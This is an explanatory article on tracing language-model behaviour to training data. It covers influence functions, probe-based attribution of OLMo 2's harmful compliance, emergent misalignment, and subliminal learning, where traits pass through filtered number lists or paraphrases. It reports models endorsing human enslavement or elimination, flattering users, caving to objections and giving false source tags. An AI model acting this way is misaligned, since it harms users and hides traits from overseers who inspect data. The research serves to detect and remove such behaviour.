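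The researchers conclude that high-scoring examples are relevant on average, but "do not always bear the target properties directly". This is the best evidence so far that influence functions detect something real about pre-training, but it concerns whole sets of sentences. The researchers didn't remove individual high-scoring sentences and retrain, so the results don't show that any one of them mattered.

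### Repetition, distractors and well-learned words

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation for why gradient methods miss documents that teach a fact. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They varied how many documents taught each fact, and sometimes added distractors, which looked like the test question but described a different function.

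TRAK and EK-FAC both did much worse when many documents covered the same fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its 50 top-ranked documents were the right ones, while EK-FAC's accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. Distractors reduced TRAK's accuracy to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, though the invented function names made the task easy for a word search.

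The researchers traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the ordinary loss is

$$\nabla L = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Once the model has learned from a document to predict its key word with 99% confidence, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth of what $L_{\text{odds}}$ would give. The gradient at the end of training reflects what the model could still learn from the document, which is little if it has already learned the key word. Averaging over all of the document's tokens then obscures the small remaining signal with gradients from irrelevant words.

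Using $L_{\text{odds}}$ and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one test with distractors, the share for gradient similarity rose from 1% to 100%.

Yu and colleagues also tested the change of loss on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Removing TRAK's top-ranked documents lowered the model's accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the ordinary loss and by 40% when it used $L_{\text{odds}}$. For EK-FAC, using both changes raised the drop from 30% to 46%. The new scores had therefore found documents that the model's answers depended on. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so that change may suit only documents in which a few words convey the fact.

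### How far the methods agree

If these methods measured the same thing, they should rank documents similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve of them on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity under a separate embedding model, and word overlap.

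Methods from the same family usually treated the same documents as similar, but their full rankings agreed only moderately. Methods from different families agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where random guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. These patterns were similar for all the models.

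Even two versions of the same method can produce different rankings. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, K-FAC and EK-FAC gave almost identical rankings when applied in the same way, with correlations of at least 0.97. But when the researchers saved memory by simplifying the query's gradient instead of compressing all the gradients, the correlation with the other versions fell to between 0.20 and 0.75. That comparison used only 16 pairs of test sentences for each phenomenon.

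Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to find out. Tests on practical tasks haven't settled the question either. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the DATE-LM benchmark, on which no method was best at every task, from selecting training data to finding toxic examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

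Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about what influenced a model. For example, an author seeking payment and a developer denying that her work influenced the model could each find a published method that supports their case. The fairest way to settle such a dispute would be to agree on the method before seeing its results, then retrain a smaller model several times with and without the disputed text.

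## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to the data that taught it

Facts and grammar rules are convenient for testing attribution methods because a short sentence can express them. Developers more often want to know why a model flatters its users or helps with dangerous requests, and no single sentence contains such a habit. For example, a model can flatter one user by calling a business plan brilliant and another by saying her sonnet deserves a prize, and the two replies may have no important word in common.

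An influence function needs a query, so someone studying flattery would have to pick one reply, such as the one about the business plan. The gradient of that reply's loss adds up contributions from every token, most of which are about business, so training examples about business would tend to score highly whether or not they contain flattery.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a model fine-tuned on harmful opinions. Their query was a reply that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When they grouped the influential training data by subject, the ordinary influence function ranked legal terms, tax relief and food among the top groups.

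### A direction in place of a sentence

As a model processes a text, each layer computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. One way to find the direction for flattery is to collect flattering and plain replies to the same prompts, average the activations for each group, and subtract the plain average from the flattering one.

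Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for flattering replies and (1, 2) for plain ones. The direction $v$ is then (4, 0). The strength of flattery in a new reply is the dot product of $v$ with its activations, which is 12 for a reply at (3, 7) and 4 for one at (1, 9). The second number, which might track the subject of the conversation, doesn't affect the result.

Concept Influence keeps the influence function but replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the trait's strength. For a training example $z$ and a test text $x$ with activations $a(x, \theta)$, the score is, up to a constant,

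$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x, \theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

The minus sign is there because training on $z$ moves the weights against the gradient of its loss. A positive score means training on $z$ should strengthen the trait. For the revenge reply, the top subjects became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derived two shortcuts.

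1. They ignore curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix.
2. They assume that a change in the weights shifts the activations on the training text and the test text in the same way. This removes the weights from the formula and leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, which measures how far training on $z$ pushes the activations along $v$.
3. They approximate that push by comparing the training reply $y$ with the reply $y'$ that the model would have written to the same prompt $p$. The result, $v \cdot [a(p, y) - a(p, y')]$, is called the projection difference.
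4. Dropping the model's own reply leaves $v \cdot a(p, y)$, called the vector filter.

If a training reply is more flattering than the model's own, the projection difference is positive. The vector filter also gives high scores to replies that are no more flattering than the model's own, even though the model has little to learn from them. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The Concept Influence figure excludes the time to estimate the inverse Hessian.

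### Harmful requests with a word limit

The most convincing case so far concerns a behaviour that nobody planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, was published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. It compares two versions of OLMo 2 7B that Ai2 saved just before and just after preference training with DPO.

Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95% of attempts. Other formatting instructions had similar effects.

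To find the responsible data, Xiao and Aranguri first had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the later version gave a harmful answer, and only with a formatting instruction added. For each one, they passed both versions' answers through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted. The average of the 150 differences is their probe, $b$:

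$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[\bar a(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - \bar a(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}})\big]$$

They did the same subtraction for each preference pair $j$ in the training data, using its chosen and rejected answers, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched:

$$d_j = \bar a(x_j, y_j^{\text{chosen}}) - \bar a(x_j, y_j^{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \text{score}_j = \frac{b \cdot d_j}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

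A score of 1 means the directions are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the subtraction removes much of the subject matter. The subtraction also suits DPO, which trains on the same contrast between the two answers.

As a check, the researchers added $b$ to the earlier model's activations while it generated text, a technique called steering. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but rarely complied with the same requests without one. The probe had therefore captured this specific behaviour and not just a general tendency to do harm.

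Many of the highest-ranked pairs rewarded compliance with an offensive request. In one, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The chosen answer was the poem and the rejected answer was a refusal. GPT-4o had graded the answers when Ai2 built the dataset, and it may have given high marks for following instructions. The dataset also rewarded refusals, in the lowest-ranked pairs.

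The researchers then changed the data, repeated the DPO training and tested the new models on 120 requests from real users.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, directly tests what they contributed as a group, but it doesn't show that each pair mattered. More than a third of the behaviour remained. For a removal of this size, the probe's ranking worked better than random removal, a gradient method or a language-model judge that scored toxicity. The judge and the gradient method did better when the researchers removed far fewer pairs. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320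 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

Training on a swapped pair teaches the model to refuse, so it could reduce harmful answers even if the original pair had never increased them. The 78% is therefore not a better estimate of how much the original pairs increased harmful answers. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test.

The 84% is hard to interpret because twenty models wrote the answers. If each had written an equal share, removing four of them would delete about 37% of the pairs. Each ranking method also selected a different four, so it is hard to trace the behaviour to any particular model.

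Goodfire has since tried to predict such problems before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) looks for concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, the preference data behind later OLMo models. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what a model then learned. For example, they showed that DPO would teach a model to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, though an ordinary test for flattery had shown almost no change.

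Finding the data was easier than fixing the behaviour. The same methods only partly removed the physics flattery and a habit of inventing web links. Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in 5% of the training prompts and found that deleting the relevant tokens worked less reliably for broad traits, such as overconfidence. Filtering can have little effect when a trait is spread thinly across the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues found this for OLMo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers when users objected (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

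### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. After they fine-tuned a model on programming answers with hidden security flaws, it advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not do this.

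*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients, because the code and the harmful advice have too few words in common for a text search to link them. It measured how closely the gradient of each of 6,000 insecure programming answers and 6,000 similar secure ones matched the gradients of the model's harmful replies. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, so the link was detectable in both models but weak in Qwen.

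Kowal and colleagues tested their rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned models on four datasets: harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced a judge's "evil" score in every case, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. For insecure code, they found that training on only the most influential examples raised the score from about 1% to about 10%.

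The shortcuts that used less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. Its derivation assumes that training affects activations on the training data and the test questions similarly, which is least plausible when the data is arithmetic and the question is about revenge.

When half of a dataset is harmless, a tracing method can succeed just by separating bad examples from good ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, using 5,900 pieces of career advice that were all bad. After training on them, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

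| Fifth of the advice removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the influence scores had captured something the classifier missed.

A drop of 5 percentage points is hard to confirm without repeated training runs. Each model answered 44 prompts ten times. If those 440 answers were independent, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filter, which reduces the error from sampling answers to about 1 point.

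The drop was probably small because the dataset was so repetitive. Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly the full rate of misalignment. Removing the most influential fifth still left more than 4,700 examples of bad advice.

The influence scores also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models correlated much less, and sometimes negatively. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using its own. Paulo and colleagues found that influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these properties only partly explained the ranking. They have no convincing account of why some examples matter more than others.

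Filtering can also help with ordinary post-training data. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. This reduced the success of an automated attack on the models' refusals by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language-model judge did. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, including failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems. Since the researchers removed all types of examples together, the result doesn't show which types weakened the models' safety training.

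Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked further back, to pre-training, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, to find features that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful fine-tuning, made 62% of the model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated such features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

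Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote questions and answers inspired by the documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time after training on these questions and answers, compared with 4.0% when they were inspired by random documents, at the same training settings. The documents' content therefore mattered, but so did the question-and-answer format or GPT-4o-mini's phrasing.

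Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. The models' pre-training data is secret, so the researchers searched another corpus, and they did not pre-train any model again without the documents they found.

A direction may also fail to represent the same trait in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, which made the copy more misaligned. Removing the direction extracted from the medical model itself reduced its misalignment.

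### Training a model to name its sources

A developer can train a model to output the source of its answer instead of calculating which data mattered. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learns an identifier for every pre-training document and gives one with each answer. DebugLM, by Mo and colleagues, works with whole datasets instead, adding a dataset's tag to an answer when the prompt begins with a special marker.

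During training, DebugLM uses two versions of each example, one plain and one with the marker and the tag. The training loss combines the two:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answer and tag}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight the tagged version receives. Ordinary users never see the tags because they don't use the marker. A developer can also put the marker and a tag before a question, which makes the model refuse if the question belongs to the tag's dataset. In tests, the models refused nearly all the targeted questions and almost none of the others, so a developer could use the tags to block a subject quickly.

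The tags are less reliable as evidence of where an answer came from. One of the five datasets, WMDP, contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Before this training, the Qwen model answered 77.1% of them correctly. Afterwards, it answered 78.2% correctly and labelled every answer as coming from WMDP. Most of its ability to answer these questions evidently predated the training, yet the evaluation counts all these tags as correct.

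Mo and colleagues also rewrote questions about invented authors, and the tags were still right every time. But in their example, the rewritten question still includes the author's name, Jaime Vasquez, which is enough to identify the dataset. They also tested questions that needed two sources, and counted a success if both tags appeared somewhere in ten answers, even if wrong tags appeared too.

A better test would be to put the same fact in two tagged datasets, retrain the model without one of them, and check whether the tags had correctly predicted the effect of removing it. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

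Models can also learn to describe their own habits. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned. The add-on is trained on many models with known planted behaviours. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested it on eight other fine-tuned models, and its report rate ranged from 0% to 100%. A report may be a useful lead, but the lack of one is not evidence that a model is safe.

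### BehaviorTrace and reinforcement learning

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning because the model writes much of its own training data. Leaving out one answer changes the model slightly, which changes the answers it writes next. To measure an answer's effect, a researcher could delete it and either keep all the later answers or let the model write new ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that such comparisons give the same result for a fixed dataset but can give different results in reinforcement learning.

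Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in reinforcement learning with a system called BehaviorTrace. He trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He introduced the association with ten fine-tuning examples, then gave a bonus to some of the answers containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps. A good attribution method should identify the answers that received the bonus.

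The bonus did strengthen the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the boosted answers, and the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect.

He then compared the attribution methods with a control that ranked training steps only by gradient size, without using "QZXBT". The table shows the share of top-ranked answers that were boosted.

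| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The control did slightly better than the targeted methods in two of the three runs, even though it used no information about the behaviour. The targeted methods look impressive when compared only with chance.

The explanation lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

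$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four answers all earn a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one also gets a bonus of 8, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 9, with a mean of 3 and a sample standard deviation of 4. The advantages are then 1.5 for the boosted answer and −0.5 for each of the other three. The bonus therefore created large gradients, and a method could find the affected steps from the gradients' size alone. But among the early steps in which the model had learned something, every method was close to chance.

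Nautiyal next scored individual answers. His training logs contained no text, so he generated new answers from saved models and tested whether each method ranked those with "QZXBT" above those without it. By then, 82–93% of the answers contained the word, which made an answer without it improbable. In the third run, ranking answers by probability alone gave an AUC of 0.724, better than the gradient method's 0.669.

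After he corrected for this, the results varied from run to run. The gradient's direction gave AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, while its size gave 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737, so direction did better only in the second run. That apparent success disappeared when he drew a fresh set of answers from the same saved model, and the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance.

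In all three runs, however, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed partly in the expected direction, which suggests scoring the relevant words instead of whole answers. This might not help with flattery, which has no fixed word to score. The study also covers only one small model and one algorithm.

### Controls for a claim about cause

Suppose a developer says that a collection of customer-service chats taught its model to flatter people. A high influence score for the chats would be a reason to investigate, but the claim would need several more checks to be credible.

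- **Removal and retraining.** The developer should retrain the model without the chats and, separately, without an equally large random selection. Swapping labels or adding examples of honest criticism tests a remedy, so it can't replace removal.
- **Repeated runs.** Both versions need several random seeds and fresh samples of answers. The developer should choose the measure of flattery and the threshold for success beforehand.
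- **Simple rival methods.** The attribution method should beat a word search, a judge that reads the chats, and rankings by gradient size and fluency. Agreement between complex methods is not enough, because Schoenegger and Roth found that some of it seems to come from shared words and quirks of the prompts.
- **New prompts and other abilities.** The test questions should differ from those used to find the flattery direction, and should cover subjects other than customer service. The developer also has to check that the retrained model still gives coherent, useful answers, since a model that writes nonsense will flatter less too.
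- **A planted cause.** The method should be able to find a known cause in a similar model. This should include a trait with no telltale word, because finding "QZXBT" is much easier than finding flattery.

If removing the chats changes nothing, they may still have taught the model to flatter, because another dataset could teach the same habit.

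## When the training data was written by another model

A model trained on text written by another model can pick up habits that no reader can find in that text. For example, customer-service chats written by another model could teach a model to flatter people even if the chats contain no visible flattery. A developer who reads such chats and finds no flattery therefore can't rule them out as the cause.

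Training data can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even when the text never mentions that trait. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to love owls, then has it write thousands of lists of three-digit numbers. Nobody could distinguish these lists by eye from lists the same chatbot wrote without that instruction, but a model trained on the owl-loving chatbot's lists may start to name the owl as its favourite animal.

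### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They announced it in July 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*, and published the full study in *Nature* in April 2026. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student.

1. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages. It told the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.
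2. They asked the teacher to continue short number sequences and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format, then kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these answers, without the system prompt.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The researchers tried ten animals and trees this way, and the student named each one more often after training. Numbers from a teacher with no special instruction had no such effect, so training on numbers can't by itself explain the change.

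The researchers then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes a model broadly misaligned, and had it write number sequences. This time they also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers to innocent questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Another student, trained on the misaligned model's solutions to school mathematics problems, gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, some of them endorsing the elimination of humanity, although the researchers had kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

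The filters might have missed some faint reference to owls. Cloud and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because a model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the number sequences in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, also had no reliable effect. Their strongest evidence is that most teachers failed to influence students built on a different base model, although a hidden reference should have worked equally well on those students. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which influenced each other and, according to an OpenAI developer, share the same starting weights.

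### Why the student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a simplified case, where the teacher and student start with identical weights and each takes one small training step. The argument below is for a student that minimises squared error.

1. Training the teacher to like owls shifts its weights by a small amount $d$.
2. The shift also changes the teacher's outputs on other prompts, including ones about numbers. For a prompt $x$, the change is roughly $J(x)\,d$, where $J(x)$ is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight moves.
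3. The student still has the original weights, so $J(x)\,d$ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's.
4. A training step of size $\alpha$ that reduces this gap moves the student's weights by $s = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x[J(x)^\top J(x)\,d]$.
5. Multiplying the two shifts together shows whether they point the same way:

$$d \cdot s = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\,d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's shift. If that shift affects the number outputs at all, the student moves partly in the same direction, and its preference for owls increases slightly.

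Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both zero. Its preference for owls is $a$, and its preference for the number 7 is $a + b$. The teacher's training raises $a$ to 1, so the teacher also writes 7 more often. A student that starts from the same weights and copies only the preference for 7 will raise both weights equally, to 0.5 each, and so acquire half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a model that started from different weights, the preference for 7 might be $b - a$. Copying the teacher would then lower $a$ to −0.5, reducing the student's preference for owls.

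The theorem guarantees the direction in which the student moves, but not how far. The experiments also depart from its assumptions, since the students took many steps and learned from filtered samples of text instead of the teacher's full probabilities. A much simpler experiment comes closer to the theory. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then used images of random noise to train a student with the same starting weights to copy 50 of the teacher's spare, untrained outputs. The student learned to recognise digits with high accuracy. A student with different starting weights did not, although first training it to imitate the teacher's original outputs restored part of the effect.

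Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found further evidence that the signal has no meaning in the ordinary sense. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the preference were carried by links in meaning, the noise should have weakened those links. An example of such a link is that a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives.

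### Faithful paraphrases

Many developers train chatbots on existing text that a model has rewritten, whereas few train them on random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt that told it to love a particular animal, and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal.

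After training on 10,000 of these paraphrases, a student chose the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for the eagle and under 3 for the elephant and the wolf. The difference for the owl could have been due to chance.

The researchers then gave the teacher model that preferred dolphins sentences that insulted them, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Anyone inspecting this dataset for bias would have concluded that it was biased against dolphins.

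The study relied on language models to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that no people independently validated them. A check with a second model found that the teacher had softened the insults in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which seems too few to explain an effect of this size. The study also used the same model as teacher and student throughout, so it doesn't show whether careful paraphrases would influence a different model.

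### The argument over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on one fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million entries separately. A LoRA add-on of rank 8 builds its changes from two thin tables with 65,536 entries in total, and a higher rank allows more varied changes.

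In most of the tests, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, weaker at very low and very high ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning. Transfer also varied with the system prompt. A Qwen student trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf up to 50.4% of the time, but removing the prompt for the test cut this to 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. The effect seemed to depend on words that appeared in both training and testing, such as the model's own name.

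Later work contradicted the claim about LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the peak at middle ranks disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

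Feng and colleagues also strengthened the effect without lowering the rank, by penalising large changes to the weights. Adding more number sequences strengthened it too, and full fine-tuning did pass on the preference when the dataset was far larger. The effect therefore seems to depend on how tightly training constrains the student. With little constraint, the student can learn the oddities of the number lists one by one. Under tighter constraint, it needs a simple change that fits them all, and the simplest may be to become more like a model with a preference for cats. They offer this tendency towards simple solutions as a hypothesis. For each setting, they reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so a developer using ordinary settings could see much less.

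The effect is erratic. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) raised a Qwen student's mentions of Donald Trump from 0.06% to 78% by training it only on numbers. But numbers from a teacher with a preference for elephants made the student name elephants less often. A Ministral student showed almost no effect for any trait, and the researchers suggest that something about Ministral may protect it.

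That may be too hopeful, because a null result can come from the training settings. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for good settings and got a Llama 3.1 student to name the target animal almost every time. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) also produced the effect in models that had seemed immune, by changing which parts of the student they trained.

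### Transfer between model families

Many developers train on text from other companies' models, so it matters for provenance whether teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports number-sequence experiments on three animal preferences, run between OLMo 3 and Qwen in both directions. The largest rise in any preference was 1.3 percentage points, and several fell.

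Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker effects by running thousands of tests on small models. They counted how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35.3 points among those runs. When the models had different starting weights and different orders of training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. That is still far more often than expected by chance, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but most of the effect disappears without one.

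Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. In a method called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and filters remove any answer that seems to refer to the United Kingdom. Students from other families can still pick up the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models can often spot subtle traces of the preference in this data, so the students may simply have learned from traces that the filters missed.

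### How OLMo 3 learned to give in

Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, a habit that nobody had deliberately planted in OLMo 3 7B. They asked the model factual multiple-choice questions, then objected to its correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They measured the habit as the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 objections.

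The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO, and the rate stayed there through reinforcement learning. When the user's objection named a particular wrong answer, however, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, which left almost no room for an increase.

The preference data had no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of it consisted of longer conversations, and a search found 11 cases in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. A model labelled every pair, and by its labels 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. Judging by their content, the pairs should have taught the model not to give in when users were wrong.

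The data's origin was more informative. For about half the pairs, Ai2 had used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, so a student could learn to give in more often as well as to write better answers.

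To test this, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and had other pairs of models write the answers. They trained 15 students and compared each one's rate with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the teachers of the chosen and rejected answers gave in. This number accounted for 76% of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the results. Each student started from a rate of 12.5%.

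| Teacher of chosen answers (its rate) | Teacher of rejected answers (its rate) | Ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 2.6 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 1.9 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 1.1 | 21.9% |
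| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

The student trained on the original Qwen pair gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B itself, so it can't just have been copying its better teacher. (The paper's main text puts this student's rate at 35%.) Reversing the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the chosen ones, cut the rate to 0.6%. But the reversed student scored 39% on the full set of questions, compared with 58% for the original student, partly because it often rambled until it reached the length limit.

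The two OLMo 2 rows suggest that the ratio reflects more than a gap in size. Larger models usually give in more often, but in those rows the smaller model was more sycophantic, and choosing its answers raised the student's rate. The ratio is still far from a complete explanation, because two Llama teachers with nearly equal rates produced a student at 21.9%, well above the starting point.

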